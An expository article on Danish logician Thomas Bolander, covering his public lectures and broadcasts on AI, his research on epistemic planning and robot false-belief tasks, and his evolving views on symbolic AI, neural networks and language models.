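# Thomas Bolander's public commentary on AI capabilities and risk

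## Who is Thomas Bolander, and how did he become a public voice on AI in Denmark?

Thomas Bolander is a Danish logician and computer scientist. He is professor of logic and artificial intelligence (AI) at DTU Compute, the department of applied mathematics and computer science at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). He studies social intelligence in machines, including how a computer or robot might take account of what the people around it know, believe and want. He has also explained AI to the Danish public since at least 2013, in lectures, broadcasts, popular articles and a book.

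Thomas Bolander came to AI from logic. According to DTU, he graduated there with a master's-level engineering degree in 1999, took his PhD in logic in 2004 and became professor in 2019. He had become associate professor in 2007, according to *Kunstig intelligens* ("Artificial intelligence"), the slides of a public lecture (Bolander, 2017). DTU credits him with creating epistemic planning, a branch of AI research in which a system takes other agents into account when it plans its own actions.

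Teaching probably prepared Bolander for his public role. DTU named him teacher of the year in 2006, and its informatics department did the same in 2008. From 2009 to 2013 he was head of studies at the Copenhagen University Extension, which offers university teaching to the general public. Between 2011 and 2014, according to DTU's research database, he also worked as an educational developer at LearningLab DTU, where he helped design and teach the university's training for its own lecturers. He was already experienced in teaching adults and other teachers before the earliest broadcast in that database. He has since taught AI to managers and specialists in DTU's continuing education, including its Executive MBA.

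### The terms his explanations rest on

Much of Bolander's popular work draws on one division within AI, which he explains at length in *Matematiske modeller i kunstig intelligens* ("Mathematical models in artificial intelligence"), a June 2018 article for the Danish physics magazine KVANT. In symbolic AI, one side of this division, people build systems from explicit representations and rules that they can read and change. His simplest example is the route finder in a satellite navigation system. The program stores the map as a graph, with junctions as points and stretches of road as lines between them, and finds the best way from Skælskør to Slagelse by finding the shortest path between two points. Because everything in the model is explicit, an engineer can see how the program reaches its answer, and can even prove mathematically whether a given algorithm always finds the shortest route.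 The drawback is that such systems usually have narrow abilities and do not learn from experience.

Bolander uses the term "subsymbolic AI" for AI whose knowledge lies in trained numerical weights rather than readable rules. Its main form is the neural network, a much simplified model of the brain's nerve cells. Its artificial neurons are arranged in layers, and each one combines the signals it receives from the previous layer into a single signal and passes it on. A weight on each connection sets how strongly a signal counts. Bolander gives the example of a network that tells zebras, horses and mules apart. It has one input neuron for each pixel of the picture and one output neuron for each animal, and the strongest output determines the answer. If the network labels a zebra as a horse during training, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the output for similar pictures moves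 closer to the correct one. After many examples the network sorts the animals well, but nobody can tell from the weights exactly what the sorting depends on, or prove that the network will always identify zebras correctly.

He explains the difference with a cannonball. One way to predict how far it will fly is to write down an equation of motion from the laws of mechanics and solve it. Another is to watch many shots under different conditions until the predictions become accurate, as a child learns to throw a ball without solving equations. A neural network can learn the cannon's range the second way, and its weights will contain nothing that looks like an equation of motion. Products often combine the two approaches. In 2018 Bolander described Siri and Amazon's Alexa as symbolic except for their speech recognition, which was subsymbolic.

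A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Bolander (2019) introduced the idea in *Kunstig intelligens*, the slides for a lecture on 26 November, using the example of GPT-2, a neural network model that OpenAI had presented in February. Such a model can write whole passages by adding one predicted word after another. The large language models behind ChatGPT work on the same principle, with far larger networks and far more training text.

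Bolander's example was a New Year's address that the public version of GPT-2 had generated from earlier addresses by the Danish queen. It opens plausibly enough, with thoughts on what matters in life. Then it announces an old Danish sport called "Svenskninge", gives playing times of 20:00 to 19:00, and invites the nation to send questions or comments before closing with "God preserve Denmark". People without technical knowledge can hear that the address doesn't make sense, even though its style is right.

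### The lectures

Lecturing is the largest part of his outreach. In 2022 DTU counted more than 100 public lectures or debates over the previous five years. He has spoken at Folkemødet, the yearly political festival on the island of Bornholm, at the Heartland Festival and BLOOM, and at Science & Cocktails, a public lecture series that he also helps to organise. DTU, which calls his ability to engage an audience "legendary", is his employer, but KVANT also introduced him as a leading Danish lecturer on AI in 2018. His homepage, *Thomas Bolander*, directs booking enquiries to the speakers' agency Forfatterforedrag.

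Bolander sometimes plays his audience two chorales, one by Johann Sebastian Bach and one that the composing system Flow Machines produced in Bach's style in December 2016, and asks them to vote on which is which. He did this before the Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science (Selskabet for Naturlærens Udbredelse) in September 2017 and again in the November 2019 lecture. According to DTU, many people guess wrong and afterwards begin to understand what a robot can and cannot do. Neither DTU nor Bolander gives a tally of the votes, so the exercise proves little about how well listeners in general can tell the two apart.

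The argument Bolander built around the music in 2017 explains how a wrong guess can teach people about the limits of machines. He told his audience that before the computer age, people saw high intelligence in tasks that only a few can master, and only after long training: composing, playing chess at a high level, solving complex mathematical problems, and knowing a great deal about a subject. He then showed a table of these four tasks. Computers had made headway on two of them by the 1960s, and he credited them with the other two in the 2010s, putting the mark for one in brackets. Early successes had led Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, to declare in 1957 that machines now existed that think, learn and create. Simon expected that, within a visible future, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Disappointment followed,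 and Bolander quoted the Lighthill Report of 1973, a British review that found no major impact of the promised kind in any part of the field.

Bolander used the term "short circuit" (*kortslutning*) for the reasoning behind that early optimism, which held that if a task demands immense intelligence of a human being, a computer that performs it must be immensely intelligent. A listener who has just mistaken Flow Machines for Bach can see both the appeal of this inference and its flaw, since the program has learned the regularities of one musical style and nothing follows about its other abilities. To make the point, Bolander also compared people and computers on two things almost everyone can do, making conversation and putting themselves in someone else's place, and said that people were still far superior at both. He said this in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. His warning about the short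 circuit does not depend on what computers could do at the time, although his examples of human superiority do.

Bolander also tests AI systems himself and reports the results. On 29 May 2017 he wrote to Aida, the customer-service chatbot of the Swedish bank SEB, and asked in Swedish how to open an account. The chatbot managed the first few steps, asking whether he was already a customer and whether he was over 18. When it asked whether he could identify himself with the Swedish electronic ID, he replied that he was from Denmark, and it no longer understood what he wanted. He presented this alongside figures for an internal version that the bank had used in 2016 for jobs such as resetting passwords. Its programmers had designed it to cover 15 per cent of all enquiries and to deal with half of those, or 7.5 per cent of the total. The percentages put his anecdote in proportion by showing how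 narrow the useful range of a hand-built dialogue system could be.

Another of Bolander's habits is to ask his audience when AI will reach the human level. In November 2019 he offered seven answers, from "0–10 years" to "more than 320 years (possibly never)", then showed a chart from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of past predictions, with his own lines drawn in. He had asked the same question that September. DIS, a study-abroad programme in Copenhagen where he also teaches, reported that the audience said 30 years and that people in the 1960s had said the same, though it cites no survey for the older figure. The comparison still works as a teaching device, because it makes the listeners' own guess an example of how the predicted date tends to move later as time passes.

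### The medal and the book

At the September event, Bolander received the H.C. Ørsted Silver Medal, which the Society for the Dissemination of Natural Science gives for outstanding communication of science to the public. Bertel Haarder, a former minister of education, presented it. DIS wrote that the medal was for his research on AI, but DTU and Bolander's own list, *Awards*, give communication as the reason, which fits the medal's purpose better. *Awards* also lists a third place for the best science communication of 2018 at Forskerzonen, a Danish site for articles by researchers.

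The slides for Bolander's medal lecture of 16 September are titled *Socialt intelligente robotter* ("Socially intelligent robots") and subtitled "as far as they can become so" (Bolander, 2019). He asked how to keep future robots and computers from becoming social illiterates, a question he had put to an audience the year before in *Matematikken i AI* ("The mathematics in AI") (Bolander, 2018). To show why it matters, he described TUG, a delivery robot in American hospitals that announced its arrival in the same way whether the ward was busy or quiet. One staff member, who was on the telephone at the time, threatened to kick it in the camera. He then demonstrated R2DTU, his group's own Pepper robot. The lecture shows how closely his outreach and research are connected, since the annoying behaviour he described to the public is also the problem he researches.

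His book appeared two months later, in November 2019. DTU gives its title as *Hvordan ser fremtiden ud med kunstig intelligens* ("What does the future look like with artificial intelligence"). On 8 November the popular science site Videnskab.dk published an article, labelled as a book presentation, on whether robots can acquire artificial social intelligence and how people should tackle the problems that come with it. The book evidently covered the theme of his medal lecture too. He has also written a chapter in an upper-secondary mathematics textbook that draws on recent AI research, and has served on the board of Matematikcenter, which gives school pupils free homework help.

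### Radio, television and the press

Bolander was already appearing in broadcasts in 2013. DTU's first entry, *Videnskabens Verden på P1* (2013), is for an hour-long edition of a science programme on the national radio channel P1 on 22 October 2013. DTU's *Intelligens og maskiner* (2014) ("Intelligence and machines") records another appearance on P1, on 5 March 2014. He was on air twice on 10 June 2014, when the news was that a computer had fooled people. DTU's *24syv Morgen* (2014) lists the morning programme of the station Radio 24syv, under the headline "Supercomputer fools human", and DTU's *Computeren har narret mennesket* (2014) ("The computer has fooled the human") lists a television item. Four more media contributions followed between December 2015 and March 2016.

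DTU's entries for these programmes list titles and dates but don't quote him. They show that Danish editors were turning to him by 2014, but not whether he agreed with the headlines.

In these sources, Bolander first discusses the subject in a lecture from September 2017. He presented the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In the test, a human judge converses with a computer and a person and has to work out which is which. Bolander told the audience that Turing's original question is hard to test, but that people can test whether a computer can behave indistinguishably from a human. He then showed a conversation between two copies of Cleverbot, one of the most successful programs in the Loebner competition, where the aim is to make people believe they are talking to a person. He introduced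 the conversation as the ultimate small talk.

He has written most regularly for Videnskab.dk. The title of a February 2021 article there states that the robot colleague of the future must be able to understand what people want. In September 2025 the site listed him as a contributor to a piece on new research into when customers prefer chatbots and AI agents to human staff. By then he had also taken part in public inquiries into technology, including the SIRI Commission and the Danish government's expert group on tech giants, and in 2024 he received the DAIR Lifetime Achievement in AI award. His list of awards gives no reason for the DAIR award, so it is weaker evidence of his standing as a communicator than the Ørsted medal.

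In the most recent article, *Humanoide robotter* ("Humanoid robots", 25 May 2026), Bolander (2026) discusses the news that a humanoid robot had completed a half-marathon in China. He asks whether a household robot that can cook, vacuum and fetch milk from the shop is now close, and says the question is "not entirely simple" to answer.

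## What has his research shown about machines that reason about other minds?

Bolander's research has shown that a robot can work out what several people believe, including what they believe about one another, provided that it detects what they do and the actions are simple. It has also shown that no algorithm can solve every planning problem that involves such beliefs. A household robot like the one he discussed in May 2026 would need some of this ability, at least to stay out of people's way and avoid repeatedly telling them things they already know. He came to the subject through work on machines that reason about themselves.

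### From self-reference to modal logic

In his PhD, Bolander worked on agent introspection, meaning an agent's reasoning about its own knowledge, beliefs and plans. He explained why in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of AI. He said that an agent has to understand its own role among others to help them, and has to recognise the gaps in its knowledge to fill them deliberately.

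One way to formalise knowledge is to treat "known" as a predicate that applies to names of sentences, much as "red" applies to names of things. The language can then contain a sentence D, "this sentence is not known". Two plausible rules are that whatever the agent knows is true, and that the agent knows whatever the theory can prove. Under the first rule, if the agent knew D, D would be true, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D. But this is D itself, so the theory has proved D, and by the second rule the agent knows it. The theory contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this result Montague's theorem.

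Bolander listed three remedies: adopt a non-classical logic, restrict the rules for knowledge, or express knowledge with a modal operator. He mostly restricted the rules in his PhD, but by 2014 he preferred the operator. A modal operator attaches to a whole formula, as the word "not" does, so K<sub>a</sub>p means "agent a knows p". Because the operator never applies to the name of a sentence, no sentence can refer to itself. Reasoning with operators also often takes less computation.

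The drawback is that self-referential sentences disappear from the language, and knowledge falls into fixed levels: knowledge of facts, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. Bolander chose propositional modal logic, which also has no way to express "some" or "all". It therefore cannot express "I believe that some of my beliefs are false", an example from his thesis. He still found such sentences interesting, but he wanted to study how knowledge changes when something happens, and most work on that used the propositional version. The fixed levels worried him less, because people seem to reason in levels too, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth.

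In that answer, Bolander numbered the levels differently from psychologists. He called knowledge of facts first-order and knowledge about knowledge second-order, and said that children master second-order knowledge at around four. Psychologists count only the beliefs a child attributes to someone else, so they call the test that children begin to pass at about four a first-order task. Bolander uses the psychologists' numbering in his papers on false beliefs and in a later answer in the same interview.

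### Planning with boxes

Planning, in AI, means computing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. In his 2018 KVANT article, Bolander illustrates it with a robot that moves lettered boxes. The action Put(x, y), which places x on top of y, has a condition that must hold beforehand and an effect:

- Precondition: On(x, z) ∧ ¬∃u On(u, x) ∧ ¬∃w On(w, y)
- Effect: ¬On(x, z) ∧ On(x, y)

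The precondition is that x is on something, z, and nothing is on top of x or y. Afterwards x is on y and no longer on z. Suppose C is on B and B is on A. Putting C on the floor changes this state to "C is on the floor and B is on A". (The floor has to be an exception to the rule that nothing can be on top of y, since it can hold several boxes.) If the goal is alphabetical order with A on top, the robot can calculate that two more moves will achieve it, B onto C and then A onto B. It finds this plan with the same kind of search that a route finder uses, with arrangements of boxes in place of road junctions.

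The robot can no longer calculate a single plan when it cannot see all the letters. In Bolander's two-robot example, robot 0 sees only the top letter, which is C, and robot 1 sees only the middle letter. There are six possible orders, written here from top to bottom. A 0-link joins two orders that robot 0 cannot tell apart, because the top letter is the same, and a 1-link joins two that robot 1 cannot tell apart, because the middle letter is the same. Together they form a ring:

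CAB –0– CBA –1– ABC –0– ACB –1– BCA –0– BAC –1– CAB

Robot 0 sees C, so it considers only CAB and CBA possible. It can't sort the boxes yet, but the two orders have different middle letters and no 1-link between them. Robot 0 can therefore tell that robot 1 knows which order is right, so it asks robot 1 whether the middle letter is A. If it is, the order is CAB and sorting takes four moves, because A has to go on the floor before B can go onto C. If not, the order is CBA and the three moves above are enough.

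Bolander's article stops once robot 0 knows what to do, but the ring also shows what each robot knows afterwards. A "yes" that both robots hear removes every order without A in the middle, leaving CAB and BAC, joined by a 1-link. Robot 0 now knows the whole order. Robot 1 still doesn't know whether C or B is on top, but it knows that robot 0 knows, since robot 0 could identify either order from its top letter. A "no" leaves CBA, ABC, ACB and BCA. Robot 0 again knows the order. Robot 1, which sees B, cannot rule out ABC, and in that case robot 0 would still not know whether the order was ABC or ACB. So robot 1 doesn't know whether its answer was enough for robot 0 to work out the order.

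Dynamic epistemic logic generalises this calculation. It describes a situation as a set of possible worlds and an action as a set of possible events, with links for each agent in both sets. The events need links because an agent may be unsure which one took place. To compute the new situation, the program pairs each world with every event that could happen in it. It links two pairs for an agent if that agent could confuse the two worlds with each other and the two events with each other. Epistemic planning searches for a sequence of such actions that leads to the goal.

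*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) shows that a planning goal may concern what people know, using the example of a father collecting a birthday present for his daughter. In the simplest version, he goes to the post office, picks up the parcel, goes home and wraps it. If there are two post offices, he may have to find out which one has the parcel. If the present is to be a surprise, he must also choose actions that keep his daughter from learning about it.

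### How hard is epistemic planning?

The plan existence problem asks whether any sequence of the available actions reaches the goal. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, proved that an algorithm can always answer this question for one agent, but no algorithm can do so for several. The single-agent result assumes a finite number of basic facts and an agent that knows what it knows and what it doesn't know. The algorithm merges worlds that have no relevant differences, leaving a finite number of situations to search.

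With several agents, the situations can grow without limit. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* with two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When a message gets through, its sender doesn't know that it did, so the other general sends the messenger back with a confirmation, but doesn't know whether that will arrive. Each delivery adds one more level of "he knows that I know" and one more possible world. The generals can reach any chosen level, but they never reach common knowledge, in which all the levels hold at once.

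Bolander and Andersen proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. They used Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, and represented each tape cell in use by a possible world and each step of the machine by an action. The links between neighbouring cells alternate between two agents, which keeps the cells in order. With only one agent of the assumed kind, every cell would be linked to every other, and the order would be lost. The planning problem has a solution exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The proof needs either goals about common knowledge or a third agent. A systematic search will find a plan if one exists, but may run for ever if none does.

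In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Aucher and Bolander found that epistemic planning remains undecidable even when actions change only beliefs, not physical facts. This holds for two agents, and also for a single agent that knows what it knows but may be unaware of its own ignorance. Whether planning is decidable for one agent therefore depends on what that agent is assumed to know about its own knowledge.

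Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem solvable. The two most important limit how many layers of knowledge an action's precondition may mention and whether the action may change facts. "The parcel is here" has no layers, "Anne knows that the parcel is here" has one, and "Bill knows that Anne knows that the parcel is here" has two. One combination of these restrictions was still unresolved in 2020, and Achilleos settled it in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026).

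| Layers of knowledge in preconditions | May actions change facts? | Can an algorithm always decide, with several agents? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| None | Yes, depending on facts alone | Yes |
| One | No | No (open until 2026) |
| One | Yes, depending on facts alone | No |
| Two | No | No |

A puzzle from the 2020 survey belongs to the class that Achilleos settled. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6, and they know that the numbers are consecutive. They may say only whether they know each other's number. Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says that she does not know Bill's number, which rules out 0 for her, because with 0 she would have known that he had 1. Bill now knows that she has 2 and says that he knows. Anne knew that Bill had either 1 or 3, and with 3 he would still be unsure, so she concludes that he has 1. This puzzle is easy, but Achilleos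 proved that no single method can decide every problem built from actions of this sort.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The generals' problem falls in a decidable class even though its situations grow forever, and Bolander and Andersen pointed out that a robot's planner would have a time limit anyway. In the 2014 interview, Bolander cited description logics, used to reason about medical terminology, which scale surprisingly well to large databases despite terrible worst-case performance. That is a reason for hope, though it doesn't show that epistemic planning will scale as well. In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2025), Bolander, Burigana and Montali proposed an algorithm that limits the depth of reasoning.

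### False beliefs, on paper and on a robot

In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) set out to formalise false-belief tasks so that a computer could solve them. In one of these, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally believes the marble is, and the right answer is the basket. Bolander wanted a method that would work for many such tasks, with no fixed limit on the levels of belief, and in which each step of the story would translate naturally into an action.

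His first version gave the right answer, but it failed when he tried a shortened story in which Sally never leaves the room. In the formalisation, Sally still believed that the marble was in the basket, although she had watched Anne move it. This happened because he had written "Sally does not notice" into the action itself. He corrected this by making the links in an action depend on who can currently see whom. Anne's action is then the same in both stories, and what Sally comes to believe depends on whether she is present.

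The change also makes the models much smaller. An action that some agents see and others miss needs only two events, while the standard formalism needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> + 1 for n agents, or 513 for ten. The same method handled a second-order story in which John secretly watches through a window as Mary moves his chocolate from a drawer to a box. Mary believes that John believes it is still in the drawer. Bolander expected the method to work at every level of nested belief but left the proof for later. It could not yet handle stories in which somebody lies.

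Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put the method on a Pepper robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes, all with printed markers, while two cameras followed their movements. Neural networks recognised faces, bodies and speech. The system turned the camera data into logical actions and updated its model of who believed what.

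Fifty people who did not know the robot took part in 25 experiments, playing Sally and Anne. The robot identified the false belief correctly in all 25. In most of them, however, the participants had to repeat at least one action because the robot had missed it, usually when someone moved a cube so fast that the image blurred. The perfect score therefore measures the robot's reasoning once it had the right input.

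Dissing and Bolander also devised a second-order task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, which they hadn't programmed for that story. Person A leaves, and B moves the red cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves too. C puts the cube back in box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B are now both right about where the cube is, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly when asked where A believed that B believed the cube to be. As far as Dissing and Bolander knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before. They don't report how many trials of this task they ran.

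The robot could also use its model to help people. When a person said they had come for a particular cube, it told them where the cube was only if they had a false belief about its location. The TUG hospital robot from Bolander's medal lecture did not limit its speech in this way.

The demonstration was still narrow. People could only move cubes and come and go. The robot assumed its own view of the world was correct, so it could not discover that it had been wrong. To infer people's intentions, it did little more than treat a hand near a box as a sign that the person wanted something from it.

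### Attention as a way to cut the work down

Outside the laboratory, a robot would face far more facts and far more people. *Attention in Epistemic Planning*, a project that Bolander leads from 2025 to 2029, is modelled on people's ability to ignore most things. DTU Compute's *DFF Research Project 2025-2029* gives the example of a robot that is fetching coffee for a patient and doesn't need to consider what one doctor knows about another doctor's knowledge of the patient's beliefs. The project aims to build attention into the logic, develop planning algorithms from it, and test them in simulations and on humanoid robots.

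An early result concerns how machines can reason about people's attention. Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025), in *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, describe Ann, who is reading a job applicant's CV. She attends to the publications and overlooks the contributions to diversity, yet believes she is attending to everything. In the logic, an agent who does not attend to a piece of information mistakes the event for one that did not contain it. An AI system that has read the whole CV can represent both what Ann missed and her mistaken confidence. Earlier logics covered only attention to simple facts, while this one also covers attention to what other people believe or attend to. It builds on the conditional links from the Sally-Anne work, and its models can be exponentially smaller than standard ones. The CV case is a worked example, and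 the logic has not yet been shown to find bias in real reviewers.

DTU Compute also lists a 2026 paper by Bolander and Hermine Grosinger on beliefs and expectations. The paper uses plausibility models, which rank possibilities by how likely an agent thinks they are, so that a robot can reason about when a timely remark would keep someone out of trouble. In 2020, Dissing and Bolander had named such models as the way to handle correcting false beliefs.

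### The same tests for language models

A language model takes a false-belief test as text and answers from trained weights rather than an explicit model of who saw what. It can therefore accept any story that someone can write down, whereas Bolander's 2014 method needed a person to translate the story into formulas, and the 2020 robot could handle only cubes, boxes and people coming and going.

A high score shows that a model answers those particular stories correctly, but not how it does so. Psychologists have used stories like Sally-Anne since the 1980s, so a model's training text may have included many of them, and the model may have learned to answer with the object's original location. Altered stories can test for this. If Sally stays in the room, most of the wording can remain the same, but the right answer changes from the basket to the box. Bolander's first formalisation passed the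 original story and failed this alteration, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

A wrong answer to an altered story is not conclusive either, because the model may have overlooked the changed detail rather than failed to reason about beliefs. A tester can check by also asking where Sally was when Anne moved the marble. Dissing and Bolander could tell these failures apart more easily with the robot, because they could see when it had missed a movement and have the person repeat it.

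In 2023, researchers reported that language models struggled with stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something awkward without realising it. Models have changed so much since then that this is poor evidence about those of 2026. Dissing and Bolander called machine learning a "very interesting alternative" to their own method, but the two approaches still give different kinds of assurance. Dissing and Bolander could prove that their robot would pass any false-belief task made up of the actions it supports, including tasks it had never seen, as long as its perception worked. A language model's score, even on altered stories, covers only the stories in the test.

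## What does he think AI can and cannot do?

Bolander thinks AI can go much further, but that nobody can fully guarantee what a neural network will do. He gave his reasons in the June 2018 KVANT article, where he concluded that AI needs both symbolic and subsymbolic methods. Language models have since surpassed what he thought machines could do with language, but his caution about robots in ordinary homes has held up better.

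### The case for two kinds of AI

According to Bolander, the two kinds of AI imitate opposite levels of human thought. Symbolic AI imitates the highest level, conscious logical reasoning in words, and its builders mostly use discrete mathematics such as logic and graph theory. Neural networks imitate the lowest level, the signals between nerve cells, and typically use linear algebra and differential equations. He argued that each kind is strongest at the level it imitates.

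Perception is at the bottom end. His examples are telling dogs from cats in pictures and hearing whether someone said "tirsdag" or "torsdag" (Tuesday or Thursday). To do this symbolically, a programmer would have to write down what separates a dog from a cat, which Bolander considered difficult. A neural network needs only a large number of labelled pictures. But he wrote that AI still depended on symbolic techniques for planning and logical reasoning. Symbolic systems are also easier to change, since a programmer can make a chess program play a different game by giving it different rules.

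Symbolic and subsymbolic AI differ in the form in which the system holds its knowledge. Learning does not quite separate them, because some symbolic systems also learn, for instance by watching people play chess or whist and working out the rules. Bolander (2021) put the difference more simply in *Hjerner, kunstig intelligens og matematik* ("Brains, artificial intelligence and mathematics"), saying that people build the model in symbolic AI, while the computer builds its own in subsymbolic AI.

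In the cannonball comparison, solving the equation of motion requires a knowledge of mechanics, but people can check every step of the calculation. A network can instead learn from many shots without any mechanics, but people can neither readily inspect nor vouch for the implicit model it forms. Bolander added that networks can never be completely free of error. A robot that has to see, plan and be dependable therefore needs both kinds of AI.

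Bolander (2016) had already drawn this contrast in a November talk on trends in AI, setting "robust, predictable" against "flexible, learning". In *What is AI*, a talk for humanities researchers, Bolander (2019) called it a trade-off and illustrated it with three self-driving car crashes. He quoted a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig to explain that good results on a large data set don't make a pedestrian detector safe, because the data may leave out rare events, such as people getting onto bicycles.

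One of the three was the crash of March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was more than enough time to stop. It then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and hit her at 43.5 miles per hour (70 km/h). The crash illustrates unreliable classification, but machine learning may not be the only cause. According to the headline of the Wired article from which Bolander took the details, the car "Didn't Know Pedestrians Could Jaywalk". Assumptions about where people cross the road are the kind that programmers write into a system explicitly, and they can get them wrong.

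### Can anyone check a neural network?

Bolander's statement that neural networks allow no guarantees was too strong even in 2018. A toy version of his zebra network shows why. Suppose that two measurements of a picture, x and y, feed a single hidden neuron, and that this neuron determines both outputs:

- Hidden neuron: h = max(0, 2x − y)
- Zebra output: h
- Horse output: 1 − h/2

In one picture x is 0.9 and y is 0.2, and a change in the light can shift each of them by up to 0.1. The smallest possible value of h is then 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the zebra output is at least 1.3 and the horse output is at most 0.35. This proves, without testing every case, that the network will answer "zebra" under any lighting in that range.

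In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) also proved properties of networks with a practical purpose, advising aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network had about 300 hidden neurons. The calculation can grow very quickly with network size, so exact proofs of this kind are infeasible for a network the size of a large language model.

Bolander's example is easier to defend than his general statement, because whether a system can be proved correct depends on the task as well as on the kind of AI. He is right that nobody can prove that a network will always identify zebras correctly, because no formula defines which pictures show a zebra. But for the same reason, nobody could prove this of a symbolic program either. An engineer can prove that a route finder works because "shortest path" has an exact definition, but even that proof does not help a driver whose map doesn't show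 that a road is closed.

On inspection he was more careful, since he wrote only that people cannot *readily* see what a network's classification rests on. His cannonball claim went further: nobody could examine the weights and derive anything like an equation of motion. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did something close to this for arithmetic. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then studied its weights and internal signals to find out how it did so. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and to add the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

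cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had given it this formula. An explicit law can therefore sometimes be recovered from trained weights, at least in a small network with a tidy task.

Bolander's description is still close to the truth for the large models that people use. In *AI udvikler sig hurtigere, end vi kan nå at forstå den* (2026) ("AI is developing faster than we can manage to understand it"), a sponsored Computerworld article from September, his DTU colleague Søren Hauberg calls the training of AI models a rather "hope-based" approach, because nobody knows whether the models have learned the patterns people wanted. He calls for far more systematic testing before AI takes over central tasks.

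### Putting the two together

Bolander was looking for combinations of the two methods before he wrote the KVANT article. In a November talk to DTU alumni, Bolander (2017) showed a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game Breakout, and described it as a mixture of neural networks and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to a reward, here a higher score. He called reinforcement learning symbolic, which is unusual. Programmers write the learning procedure explicitly, but what the program learns about the game is stored in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. By the definition he gave a year later, the program is almost entirely subsymbolic and therefore a weak example of combining the two methods.

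At a logic conference on 26 October 2023, Bolander (2023) presented *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, which describes a design for a robot with two layers. The perception layer uses deep neural networks to turn signals from the robot's sensors into descriptions of what is happening. The cognition layer above it uses dynamic epistemic logic and planning to decide what to do. The design applies his 2018 conclusion to a robot, and his group's Pepper robot handled the false-belief tasks in the same way.

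Other researchers still want to combine symbolic AI with machine learning, and some apply the idea to chatbots. In a 2026 talk at the University of Copenhagen's computer science department, DIKU, Thomas Troels Hildebrandt described language models as easy to use but liable to contradict established knowledge and legal rules. He said symbolic systems can be proved accurate but are tedious to build and interact with. His project combines the two to make chatbots accurate and accountable. The Swedish research programme WASP reported on a 2026 forum where specialists in machine learning, planning and knowledge representation discussed how to integrate learning with reasoning. Researchers are therefore still pursuing the approach Bolander favoured in 2018, although its supporters now have to explain what logic adds to systems that already reason well without it.

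### ChatGPT and the elephant in the room

Bolander raised this difficulty himself at the 2023 conference. Right after presenting the two-layer design, he showed a slide headed "But..." with a drawing by GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest large language model. He had asked it to illustrate "the elephant in the room" in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in scientific documents. GPT-4 produced a diagram with labels for six people, an elephant and a room.

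Bolander did not explain on the slides what the elephant stood for. Since it follows a diagram of a robot that reasons using a layer of logic, he probably meant that language models had become a rival to that layer. The drawing is itself a small piece of evidence, because a neural network had turned a figure of speech into working code, a task well beyond telling dogs from cats. He then returned to the theory of epistemic planning, without stating on the slides which approach would win.

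His earlier assessment was quite different. In 2018 Bolander wrote that researchers had very good mathematical models of strategic reasoning, as in chess, and of central parts of visual perception, but "so far" rather poor ones of linguistic and social intelligence. He therefore thought it would be very hard to build machines that came anywhere near people in those last two areas. In November 2019 he still described neural networks as suited to "perception rather than higher-order cognition".

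Language models have made both statements out of date. In 2017, SEB's chatbot lost track of the conversation when Bolander mentioned that he was from Denmark, but a current language model handles a reply like that easily. He was describing the state of the field at the time, and he qualified his claim with "so far". Researchers may still lack a good model of how people use language, since a program can write well without working as a human mind does. But he expected this lack to limit what machines could do, and it did not.

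Bolander's explanation of why AI was improving has held up better than his view of where it would stop. He wrote in 2018 that computers often make up for their low cognitive level with overwhelming computing power. In the 2019 talk, he listed three reasons why networks had gone from recognising handwritten letters in the 1980s to industrial use: much more computing power, much more data, and small but powerful changes in design. Large language models came from the same three factors, but in 2019 he connected them with pattern recognition and not with conversation.

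By March 2024 his tone had changed. A little over four years earlier, he had entertained an audience with GPT-2's nonsensical imitation of Queen Margrethe's New Year's addresses. Now, in an interview with DTU, he called ChatGPT "too good to ignore" and mentioned that the Queen had spoken about AI in her last New Year's address. He said of AI's development, "I think this is only the beginning." He thought AI models had by no means reached their limit, and he compared the technology to a Swiss Army knife that keeps getting new tools.

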